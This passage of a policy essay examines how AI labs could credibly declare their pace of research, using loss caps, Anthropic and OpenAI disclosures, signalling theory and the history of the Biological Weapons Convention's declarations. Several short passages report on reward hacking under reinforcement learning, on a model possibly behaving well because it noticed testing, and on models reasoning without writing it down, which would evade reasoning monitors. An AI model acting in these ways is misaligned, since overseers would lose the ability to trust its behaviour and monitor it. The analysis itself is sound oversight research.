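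OpenAI's scores on broad capability indices have not accelerated nearly as much as its improvement in loss. In a research note of December 5, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested that this may be because models differ in how well they use many output tokens. Loss measures a prediction made in one step, while most benchmarks let a model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. A model could therefore get much better at the single step without gaining as much from the long chain. METR presented this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Until someone tests it, a rival can't tell from a fall in loss how much a model's abilities have improved.

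### A shared limit on loss

Pachocki argued that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better compression of text, which is mathematically equivalent to better prediction. Loss measures how well a model predicts text, so it could serve as a common benchmark regardless of how much of the research AI had automated. The labs would then not have to agree on how to count AI's share of the work.

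He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. In the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example of a milestone was a successor to today's method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning, because he expects today's method to become less reliable as loss falls. "We must establish a stopping point," he told MIT Technology Review in December.

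Loss is attractive for this purpose because it sums up a broad range of ability in one number, doesn't top out as benchmarks do, and can be measured before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki also admitted that labs' figures are hard to compare, don't correspond to any specific danger, and leave out progress made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low the loss can go. He did not say who would judge whether a lab had kept to the limit.

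### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised OpenAI's disclosure and disclosed his own company's losses in return. The table lists some of these losses, as reported by 机器之心, beside OpenAI's. The last column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which higher scores are better.

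| Model | Loss on its developer's own code | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Anthropic internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
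| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The losses in the two columns are not comparable, although they make Anthropic's models appear to predict text about three times as well as OpenAI's. Each company tests on its own code, and one codebase may be far more repetitive than the other. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the average loss per token. If the logarithms for a passage add up to 300, a model that divides the passage into 300 tokens has a loss of 1.0, and one that divides it into 400 has a loss of 0.75, though both predicted the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead would correct for the difference in tokens but not the difference in code.

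A rival can therefore compare only the shapes of the curves. Anthropic's curve also steepens, though the fall is spread over a longer period. Its loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in June 2024, stayed there through three versions of Sonnet, and had fallen to 0.250 by April 2026.

Kaplan's figures also show how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its products, which competitors previously had to guess. The August internal model had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which customers got later. The September internal model was still ahead of every public Claude on both measures in early December, a lead of more than two months.

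Calculating a developer's pace requires keeping its internal and public models separate. Between August and November, the loss of Anthropic's best public model fell by 0.011 and that of its internal model by 0.013, so the two were improving at about the same speed. But comparing August's public model with November's internal model would give a fall of 0.023, making Anthropic's progress look about twice as fast as it was. Any agreed form for declaring loss would have to specify which models count and on which dates.

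Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed at the same time that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had needed fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, often far fewer. California and New York use that figure to decide which models their AI safety laws cover. Kaplan added that, as methods improve, a developer might stay at the frontier indefinitely without any training run exceeding that threshold. A rival that judges Anthropic by the size of its training runs would therefore underestimate it. Total compute still matters, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

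### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning. In the table, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 is weaker than o3 despite its clearly lower loss, so a limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. The index has its own bias, since Anthropic tests Claude in the best configuration it has and OpenAI's models in publicly available ones. That doesn't affect this comparison because all the models are OpenAI's.

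Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. He used open-weight reasoning models because outsiders can measure their loss directly. Among models with the same loss, scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier of open-weight reasoning models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the big laboratories' models are similar, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov isn't confident that they are. A cap would also give laboratories more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, so the share of progress it doesn't prevent could grow.

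Kaplan argued that a cap could make matters worse, because labs that could not improve their pretraining would apply much heavier reinforcement learning to smaller models. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue the reward instead of doing what people wanted. More intense training amplifies this fault. As evidence, Kaplan cited automated audits of four recent models, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. The scores fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, which has the weakest pretrained base, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which has the strongest.

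That support is thin because it comes from only four models, all from one company. Kaplan acknowledged that Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well for that reason. OpenAI's opposite worry also has some evidence. As loss falls, models can do more without writing their reasoning down, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitors built on better pretrained models to improve as well. The two companies disagree about which stage of training is more dangerous, and neither has shown that it is right. The dispute matters less for a declaration than for a limit, because a lab can report both its loss and an index score, and a rival who has both will notice if progress shifts from one stage to the other.

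### Progress held in reserve

A cap on loss could also hide progress that has not yet gone into a model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) call this an overhang in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Suppose OpenAI agreed to keep its loss at 0.73 for a year. Its researchers would go on testing ideas on small models and finding better ways to train. OpenAI would truthfully declare the same loss every quarter, while the loss it could reach with one full training run kept falling. If OpenAI broke the agreement, or a thief took the methods to another developer, a year of improvements could go into a model at once, with no warning to a rival that had been reassured by the declarations.

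The same group would prefer an agreement that also limited progress in training methods. A lab might declare how much compute it needs to train a small model to a fixed loss, since that figure would keep falling during a freeze. The lab would have a reason to refuse, because rivals would learn something about its methods from the figure.

Larsen and colleagues nonetheless favour a cap on loss, even a flawed one, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They see the overhang as a drawback of nearly every way to slow down AI, and a delay can be worth having even if some of the progress returns later. They worry less than Kaplan about comparing labs, because a third party could easily assemble one test set for everybody. They are more concerned that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn them into superhuman AI researchers.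 In that case, loss could stay flat during the period rivals most need to know about.

Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, how much AI speeds up research, and how far people remain involved. Developers can also easily make loss look worse than it is, because customers never see it. Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the labs with access similar to that of employees, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. Google had published no comparable curve when Mowshowitz called on it and the other frontier developers to publish one at the end of November.

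### Pauses and delays

The companies also announced that they had slowed some of their own work. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning while it strengthened security, testing and monitoring, Pogorelec reported. On November 30, Brockman and Sam Altman described a broader pause. They wrote that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief. They did not name any outside body that had checked the pause.

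It is unclear whether these were two pauses or one. A rival would want to know when each began and ended, which models it covered, and whether the idle chips went to other research, but it could not learn this from OpenAI's results. By the end of November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and measured a much lower loss on an internal model, and either might have come sooner without a pause. A rival that already trusted OpenAI could take the announcement as a sign of good intentions, but one that did not would have no reason to change its mind.

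On the same day, in a sequel to his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks and use the time for alignment research and for protecting its models' weights from theft. The company would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research into making AI more capable, which gives evaluators time to examine the model first.

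A promise about the future is easier to test than a report about the past, because outsiders know when to look. A large training run uses a great deal of power, so outsiders might be able to tell if one didn't happen. But if McCandlish is right about how little compute most Claude models need, the missing run would be a smaller part of Anthropic's total compute than outsiders tend to assume. Outsiders would see almost no sign of the 14-day wait, since it affects only which model Anthropic's researchers use, and confirming it would require access to the company's internal records. If the rule had applied to the three internal models in the table, researchers would have waited a total of 42 days for new models, using the previous model during each wait.

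In December the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of its length. An overhang helps explain how the effect could be so small, since experiments on smaller models can continue during the delay and the run then starts with better methods. A rival that slowed down by six weeks in return would have given up much more than it received. The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to accept some disadvantage than of its pace.

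Anthropic's record also gives rivals a reason for doubt. On November 18, twelve days before Amodei's announcement, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Those commitments were public, but nobody outside the company could stop it from withdrawing them. Anthropic could likewise cut short the six-week delay or abandon the 14-day wait, and rivals might not find out if it abandoned the wait.

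## When is a rival's declaration worth believing?

When Lab B declares that it is not speeding up its research, Lab A must decide whether B is a restrained lab telling the truth or a racing lab hiding its pace. The declaration helps A decide only to the extent that a restrained lab is more likely to make it than a racing one. Economists and political scientists have studied the same problem since the 1970s in job applicants, sellers and hostile governments.

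### How far evidence should move a rival

Suppose lab A thinks its rival, lab B, is equally likely to be restrained or racing. Suppose also that 95 of every 100 restrained labs would publish a statement promising caution, and that 80 of every 100 racing labs would too, because the statement wouldn't slow them down and might make a competitor less wary. Of the 175 labs that would publish, 95 are restrained, so a statement from B should raise A's estimate of the chance that B is restrained from 50% to about 54%. Now suppose B instead lets outside evaluators work in its offices for three months, which 60 of the restrained labs would accept but only 6 of the racing ones. Of those 66 labs, 60 are restrained, so A's estimate should rise from 50% to about 91%.

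This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of restraint afterwards = odds before × (share of restrained labs that would do it ÷ share of racing labs that would)

The last term is about 1.2 for the statement and 10 for the act. In the earlier example, A was better off skimping on safety tests if it thought there was more than a 10% chance that B had accelerated. The statement leaves that chance at 46%, while the act lowers it to 9%.

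A more suspicious rival needs more evidence. If A initially sees only a 20% chance that B is restrained, the same act raises it to 71%. A second act of the same strength would raise it to 96%, but only if racing labs that faked the first act were no more likely than other racing labs to fake the second. A lab that sets out to deceive will probably fake both.

Only 5 restrained labs would withhold the statement, compared with 20 racing labs, so if a lab says nothing, A should lower its estimate of the chance that the lab is restrained to 20%. Labs therefore have good reason to make the statement, even though making it barely raises A's confidence in them.

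All these shares are invented, and in practice A would have to guess them. The guess about racing labs matters most. If 20 of them would admit the evaluators instead of 6, A's belief would rise only to 75%.

### Cheap talk

Theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In the classic analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), one party knows something and sends a message about it, and the other then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its own behaviour, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.

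Suppose B's research is running at between 1 and 2 times last year's pace, with every speed equally likely, and A will match whatever speed it expects of B. B wants A to go 0.1 slower than B, and cares only how far A ends up from that target. If A took B's figures literally, B would understate its pace by 0.1. A would learn to add 0.1 back, B would subtract more, and soon A could not learn B's pace from exact figures.

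B can still credibly tell A whether its speed is below or above 1.7. A then runs at the midpoint of the range that answer implies, which is 1.35 for "below" and 1.85 for "above". If B's speed is exactly 1.7, it wants A to run at 1.6, which is equally far from both. A slower B prefers to answer "below" and a faster B prefers to answer "above", so neither gains by lying. But if B wanted A to run at least 0.25 slower than B itself, its answer would not be credible for any dividing line, and A should ignore it.

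A lab that declares a broad range for its pace of research may be more believable than one that declares a precise figure. How broad the range must be depends on which game the labs are in. In an assurance game, a lab that is holding back wants its rival to know that. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab wants its rival to go slowly however fast the lab itself is going, so the rival has no reason to believe its declaration.

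Repetition can make declarations more credible. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI models report their own uncertainty, cites Sobel's 1985 result that a sender in a long relationship may be more honest in order to build credibility. For quarterly declarations, this works only if A eventually finds out whether B told the truth and B expects to need A's trust later. Even then, a lab could report honestly for three years and lie in the quarter when its models began to improve themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models another case, in which lying carries a penalty and statements are therefore no longer pure cheap talk.

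### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how an employer can tell good applicants from poor ones before hiring them. In its numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. Education makes nobody more productive, but a unit of it costs the first group 1 and the second group, who find studying easier, only 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everybody else. Workers in the second group get the 1.5 units, because this costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. Workers in the first group get none, because the same education would cost them 1.5. Any threshold between 1 and 2 units separates the groups. If education cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer couldn't tell them apart.

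The same reasoning applies to a lab that delays a training run. Suppose A's trust is worth $400 million to B, and each week of delay costs a restrained lab $50 million and a racing lab $100 million. A racing lab won't fake a delay of more than four weeks, and a restrained lab will accept up to eight, so a five-week delay convinces A that B is restrained. If A insisted on seven weeks, it would learn nothing more and a restrained B would waste another $100 million. Spence found the same waste in his example, where raising the threshold hurts only the better group.

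But a racing lab may gain more from being trusted, because it can win if its rival relaxes. If trust is worth $800 million to the racing lab, it too will accept a delay of up to eight weeks, and no delay, however expensive, will show which kind of lab a rival is.

### Costs now and costs later

Political scientists adapted the idea to governments. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a signal costly. They can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, typically because voters would punish them. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more, based on when the sender incurs the costs and whether its later conduct changes the amount. Installment costs arise later whatever the sender does, like the upkeep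 of a military base. The sender incurs reducible costs at the start but can recover them by keeping its word.

*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds to AI.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping its word | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Registering algorithms; building large test facilities |
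| Tied hands | Later | The sender pays nothing | Public policy statements; public promises to test models |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing verification; accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now | The sender recovers some or all of it | More interpretable models; work on AI standards |

Real signals usually combine several types. Anthropic's training delay of late 2026, for example, used up time and put the company's reputation at stake. Quek points out that a sender may also be able to stop the installments. A lab that agrees to continuing verification could end it when a rival most needs it.

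A rival judges a declaration alongside everything else the lab is doing. In the study's case on the release of language models, Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, and the study treated the cost of waiting as an installment cost. OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but this was less successful as a signal of caution because ChatGPT's hugely successful release four months earlier overshadowed it.

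A small cost may not make a declaration more believable. Quek asked 1,707 American adults how likely a fictional country was to carry out a threat of war, after telling them that the signal had cost it 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible for all four kinds of cost. A cost of 2 was no better than a free signal, except when the country could recover it by following through. These were members of the public judging a threat, so the result may not carry over to executives judging a reassurance. But the exception for recoverable costs is a reason to consider deposits. A lab could place $500 million with a third party and get it back if its declarations proved accurate, provided someone could check them.

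Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, considered the hardest case for such signals, which is how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use overwhelming AI superiority to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk and installment costs fail for the reason in the $800 million example: an aggressive state gains more from keeping its adversaries calm, so it will always accept those costs to look restrained. Tied hands do little better, since a state that no longer needs the others can ignore its reputation. Even deposits could look trivial compared with what the state stands to gain. Intentions can also change when the people in charge do.

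Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the adversary is unsure that such superiority is possible or that the United States would abuse it, because then a modest gain in confidence may be enough. They suggest layering several measures. Believing a declaration of research pace also takes less trust than believing a promise of restraint, because a later change of leadership can't alter B's pace last quarter. A still has to worry about the next quarter, so B has to keep declaring.

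### Reassurance by steps

Two labs that distrust each other may both want restraint but be afraid to go first. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) showed that costly signals can solve this problem if trustworthy parties will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones.

Suppose a restrained lab values lasting mutual restraint at 10, while a racing lab, which would prefer to win, values it at 4. Lab B moves first by revealing something that its rival, lab A, could exploit. If B thinks A is as likely to reciprocate as to exploit it, a restrained B will risk a loss of up to 10 and a racing B a loss of up to 4, so a step that risks between 4 and 10 shows that B is restrained. If B thinks A has only a one-in-five chance of reciprocating, the range shrinks to between 1 and 2.5. Wary rivals therefore have to start with small steps, but a step that risks less than 1 would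 not show that B is restrained, because a racing lab would take it too. The rivals might first exchange figures on how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, and admit outside evaluators only after that has gone well.

Some international relations scholars, called offensive realists, doubt that this ever works because they think states must assume the worst about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it, but their players had far less to lose than a state or a company does. The model also depends on the trustworthy party being the bolder one, which Patell and Guest doubt is the case when the prize is overwhelming power.

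### When silence is bad news

If B can prove its pace, it may not need to sacrifice anything to be believed. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed senders who can withhold a fact but cannot lie about it. They found that every sender ends up disclosing, a result called unravelling.

Suppose the research at four labs has sped up by factors of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each lab wants to look slow and can easily prove its figure. If all are silent, a rival assumes the average of 2.5 for each. The labs at 1 and 2 then look faster than they are, so they publish. The rival now assumes 3.5 for the two silent labs, so the lab at 3 publishes as well. The rival can then infer that the last lab is at 4, and so learns all four speeds without compelling any lab to publish.

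The argument needs five conditions:

- B knows its own pace, and A knows that B knows.
- B can prove the figure, at no cost.
- B wants to look slow to everyone who will see the proof.
- A assumes the worst about silence.
- The proof gives away nothing else of value.

Most of these conditions fail for research pace. The range of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic's speed-up shows that even a lab with full access to its own records may not know its pace precisely, so it could be silent because it is unsure. Nobody outside OpenAI can reproduce the loss figures it measured on its private code. A lab about to sell shares wants rivals to think it is slow and investors to think it is fast. A lab can also choose which evidence to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lowest lifetime cost. The buyer should wonder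 which charts the salesman didn't show, and A should wonder which benchmarks B left out.

Trade secrets undermine declarations the most. Suppose B cannot prove its figure without revealing its methods, and minds revealing them as much as looking faster by 1.2. If B's figure is 3, proving that it isn't 4 gains B at most 1, so B keeps quiet, and A can no longer tell whether the figure is 3 or 4.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a related leak. A lab can prove that it has found a dangerous capability, but the warning also gives rivals a clue about how advanced its research is. Suppose the warning is worth 10 units to the lab, because defenders act on it, and verifying the finding takes effort equivalent to anywhere from 0 to 20 units, with every value equally likely. Half the time, a rival that sees the warning speeds up, which harms an advanced lab by 8 units and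 a less advanced one by 4. The advanced lab then issues a warning only if verification takes less than 6 units of effort, which happens 30% of the time. For the less advanced lab, the threshold is 8 units, so it issues a warning 40% of the time. Advanced labs could likewise be the first to drop out of a voluntary exchange of declarations, and they are the labs whose pace rivals most want to know.

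### Misread signals

All these models assume that A understands what B means. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, people with high resolve were more likely to sink costs to show it, but the receivers didn't understand the signal and were just as likely to give way without it as with it.

Differences between countries and organisations make a rival's declaration harder to judge. CSET warns that companies may count costs differently from governments, or from companies elsewhere. Patell and Guest cite a finding that Chinese military researchers consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. Such readers would take a company's declaration as Washington's, and may see its commercial sacrifice as a government subsidy. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) adds that a signal's meaning can shift over time as parties respond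 to perverse incentives.

Officials in a bureaucracy may misunderstand what their leader wants to convey, or deliberately change it, before a message is sent (Casler and Jost 2025). Receivers who get contradictory messages tend to suspect deception when the cause is confusion. AI companies have already given rivals reason for such suspicion. OpenAI's two accounts of pausing its work in 2026 are hard to reconcile, and a suspicious competitor won't attribute that to poor drafting.

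Institutional reform can make muddled signals clearer. Casler and Jost compared India before and after it reformed its foreign policy institutions in the mid-1960s. In 1962 leaders and officials had little routine contact, India's signals to China were noisy, and Beijing made misjudgements that helped cause a war. In 1965, with regular contact between leaders and officials, India conveyed its position to Pakistan clearly enough to help the two countries reach an agreement at Tashkent the next year. The comparison covers one country facing two different opponents, so the reforms may not explain all of the improvement.

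CSET considers signals noisy but necessary, and recommends that rivals rehearse them in exercises and dialogues to learn how the other side interprets them. For research pace, a lab could route every figure through one office and use definitions that both sides have agreed on. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) gives a reason to settle misunderstandings in the open, since public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation while private ones lead to conflict. If one lab thinks a rival's figure looks wrong, it should ask the rival about it before acting.

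## What did yearly declarations about biological research achieve?

Biology has the longest record of rivals declaring their research to one another. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Since 1987, members have also had forms for describing their laboratories and defence programmes each year, but no inspectors check the answers. The Soviet Union submitted the forms every year while it ran the largest secret biological weapons programme on record.

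### A ban without inspectors

A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon. The Convention therefore forbids types and quantities of agents that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so an inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would still have to establish what it was for. A country can also destroy an incriminating stock and replace it within weeks. An article in *Toward a stronger BTWC* (2006) points out that the treaty doesn't mention research. A laboratory can learn a great deal about making a weapon before anyone can show that it has begun to develop one.

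Cold War politics would have kept inspectors out anyway, because the Soviet Union refused to accept them. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because it saw little military use for them, and was willing to sign a ban it could not verify. A British draft would have let the United Nations investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped that provision. Under the final treaty, a member that suspects another of a violation can consult that member or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members each have a veto.

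The first serious suspicion arose in 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, the site of a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The US government didn't believe this but couldn't check. In 1986, with the case still unresolved, the members agreed at a review conference to exchange information every year to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Experts from 39 countries worked out the details the following spring, according to *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) by the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small group of UN officials who administer the Convention. The measures were politically binding, and members still disagree about whether that makes them compulsory.

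### The forms

The 1986 conference agreed on four measures: the first part of what is now Form A, and Forms B, C and D. A conference in 1991 added the rest. In 2011 the members made small revisions and deleted Form D, and they have changed nothing since.

| Form | What the state reports | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ticks against the forms on which it has "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" | Whether to read further |
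| A, part 1 | Name, location and work of laboratories with the highest safety standards | Where scientists can handle the most dangerous microbes |
| A, part 2 | Biological defence programmes, including facilities, staff and funding | Where permitted work comes closest to weapons work |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern of disease | Whether a suspicious outbreak has an innocent explanation |
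| C | How it encourages scientists to publish their results | Whether research happens in the open |
| D (until 2011) | Contacts between scientists, including joint research | Whether foreigners can meet the people doing the work |
| E | Laws, regulations and other measures | Whether the ban applies at home |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes | What expertise may survive |
| G | Plants that make licensed vaccines for people | Who can grow microbes in bulk |

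Iris Hunger and Nicolas Isla, who analysed the declarations in *Toward a stronger BTWC*, considered defence programmes, vaccine plants and the highest-containment laboratories the most relevant topics. Defence programmes matter most because their scientists sometimes create an offensive capability to study how to defend against it. Form C, which covers published research, is much less useful now that anyone can search the scientific literature online.

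Each return is due on 15 April and covers the previous calendar year, so the events it describes are between three and a half and fifteen and a half months old at the deadline. That delay may be tolerable for a list of buildings. But the time horizon METR measures for AI models has been doubling every 3.6 months, so AI declarations on the same timetable would be about one to four doublings out of date.

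### Who files and who reads

For decades most members didn't file. Hunger and Isla counted 19 returns in 1987 and a peak of 53 in 1996, when states expected verification to follow soon, but only 33 in 2003. By 2005 India had filed only once, in 1997, and a reader couldn't tell whether its information was still accurate. Japan didn't submit its returns for 1994 and 1996 until 1998. In 2021, for the first time, half the members filed.

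Participation has since risen quickly. The unit's chief, Daniel Feakes, reported a record 113 returns in 2024, about 60% of the membership (*The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025, an automatic transcript published by the United Nations). Another 102 had arrived by mid-August 2025, 14 more than by the same date in 2024, and the number of members that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, puts the membership at 190 after two countries joined in 2025. Feakes attributed the rise largely to training, which had reached 1,888 people from 145 member states since 2022. Voluntary donations pay for much of that training, and he warned that the progress could reverse if they stopped.

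Most returns are not public. In 2025, 65% of the members that filed chose to let only other members see their returns. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, counted 31 public returns out of 104 for 2023, so independent researchers could check fewer than a third.

Governments can read all of the returns but mostly don't. At a workshop in 2024, the unit polled about 60 of the officials who prepare their countries' returns. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' returns, 34% sometimes did, 30% hardly ever did and 29% never did. Until 2006, the UN bound the returns together, untranslated, in a volume that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in six languages. The members now have a searchable website with machine translation, but they have never asked the unit to analyse what the returns contain. The unit does count the returns, but even its counts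 are unreliable because states fill in the cover sheet in different ways.

### What the returns leave out

The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, said the main shortcomings of the declarations included low participation and poor-quality information. Hunger and Isla found that Spain had left out the funding of its defence facilities, and that Italy had listed vaccine plants without naming the diseases. Some gaps resulted from the design of the forms. One form had separate entries for a facility's staff and its contractors, but didn't specify whether the staff figure should include contractors.

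Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, 38 of them connected with national delegations. Several delegations said they start from the previous year's return and update it where necessary. This saves work, but a reader can't tell whether anyone has checked a given entry in years. Interviewees also thought that states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others couldn't learn elsewhere. States also make honest errors because they differ over what counts as biodefence. There is no formal process for asking a state about a discrepancy.

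The officials who compile the returns often lack the authority to get the facts. Feakes listed this among the main difficulties, along with shortages of staff and time. In the unit's poll, 42% had been doing the job for only one or two years. An AI company that gave the task to a junior policy officer who had no right to see the research group's compute records could file an inaccurate declaration without anyone intending to deceive.

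Even a government that filed every year could leave out important work. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small germ production plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and had copied a Soviet germ bomblet. The US government called both projects defensive but had not included either in its declarations.

### The Soviet returns

The Soviet Union hid part of its programme inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation founded in the early 1970s, shortly before the Convention came into force. At its height the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union took part in the annual exchange from 1987, but did not disclose in its returns that any of this work was meant for weapons. A state could correctly declare a laboratory's name, address and safety level while concealing its purpose.

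Hunger and Isla found that only eight countries filed every year from 1987 to 2005: Canada, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Russia (which continued the Soviet filings), Spain and the United States. In 1987 fewer than a fifth of the members filed. Very few of the rest had anything to hide, while the Soviet Union, the worst offender, did file, so filing was no evidence of innocence.

Western governments learned the truth about the Soviet programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and defected to Britain in October 1989. British and American leaders confronted Moscow privately, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. The experts saw production equipment and aerosol test chambers that were hard to explain as vaccine work, but their hosts insisted that everything was defensive.

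The Soviet Union collapsed that December. In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin banned offensive biological work, and the next month he acknowledged that the military had caused the deaths at Sverdlovsk. Russia then used the new Form F to declare an offensive programme that had run from 1946 until March 1992. It thereby admitted that the programme had continued for seventeen years while the Convention was in force, including five in which Moscow had been filing returns. But Russia denied that it had stockpiled weapons, and gave an incomplete account of what Biopreparat and the military had made. The United States and Britain did not accept the declaration as a full disclosure.

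In September 1992 the three governments agreed to settle their doubts through visits. Teams could go to non-military biological sites at any time, and the governments would work out rules for military sites later. British and American experts visited four Russian sites in late 1993 and early 1994, and Russian experts then visited American and British sites. The governments never agreed on the rules for military sites, and by the mid-1990s the process had broken down. Western teams had not entered the main military centres, where much of the weapons work had taken place. Decades later, the US State Department was still complaining that Russia's yearly declarations did not show whether it had destroyed the old programme. Since 2021 the department has assessed that Russia has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

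Form F thus produced an admission only after a defector had exposed the programme and the government responsible for it had fallen. An AI company might likewise report an undisclosed speed-up accurately once a leak had made denial pointless, or once new managers wanted to blame their predecessors. Such a report would help rivals understand what had happened, but it would come too late to warn them.

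### The failed protocol

The conference that extended the forms in 1991 also set up VEREX, a group of government experts, to study whether verification was technically possible. In 1992 and 1993 they examined 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to keeping inspectors permanently on site. They found that no single measure would be enough, but that some combinations could strengthen the Convention. The measures included declarations, which the experts considered more valuable when inspectors could also visit the declared sites.

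In 1994 the members set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By the spring of 2001 its chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a complete draft. The draft would have required members to declare, among other things, their defence programmes, highest-containment laboratories and large vaccine plants. A new international organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random and investigated suspected violations.

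The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. It argued that a cheat would hide a weapons programme at an undeclared site, so visits that found nothing at declared sites would create false confidence. It also feared that visits to its defence laboratories would show enemies which threats it could not counter, and that visits to companies would expose trade secrets. Supporters accepted that the protocol could not prove compliance, but argued that it would make cheating riskier and more expensive, and would at least give investigators a legal right to enter. Visits to declared sites alone would probably not have found a programme as well hidden as Biopreparat's, but investigators with a right of entry could have acted on Pasechnik's information without waiting for Moscow's permission.

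In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, and the review conference then under way adjourned for a year. Negotiations on the protocol never resumed, but nobody formally revoked the mandate. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) repeats the members' decision that their current talks are "without prejudice" to that mandate.

### Two formal accusations

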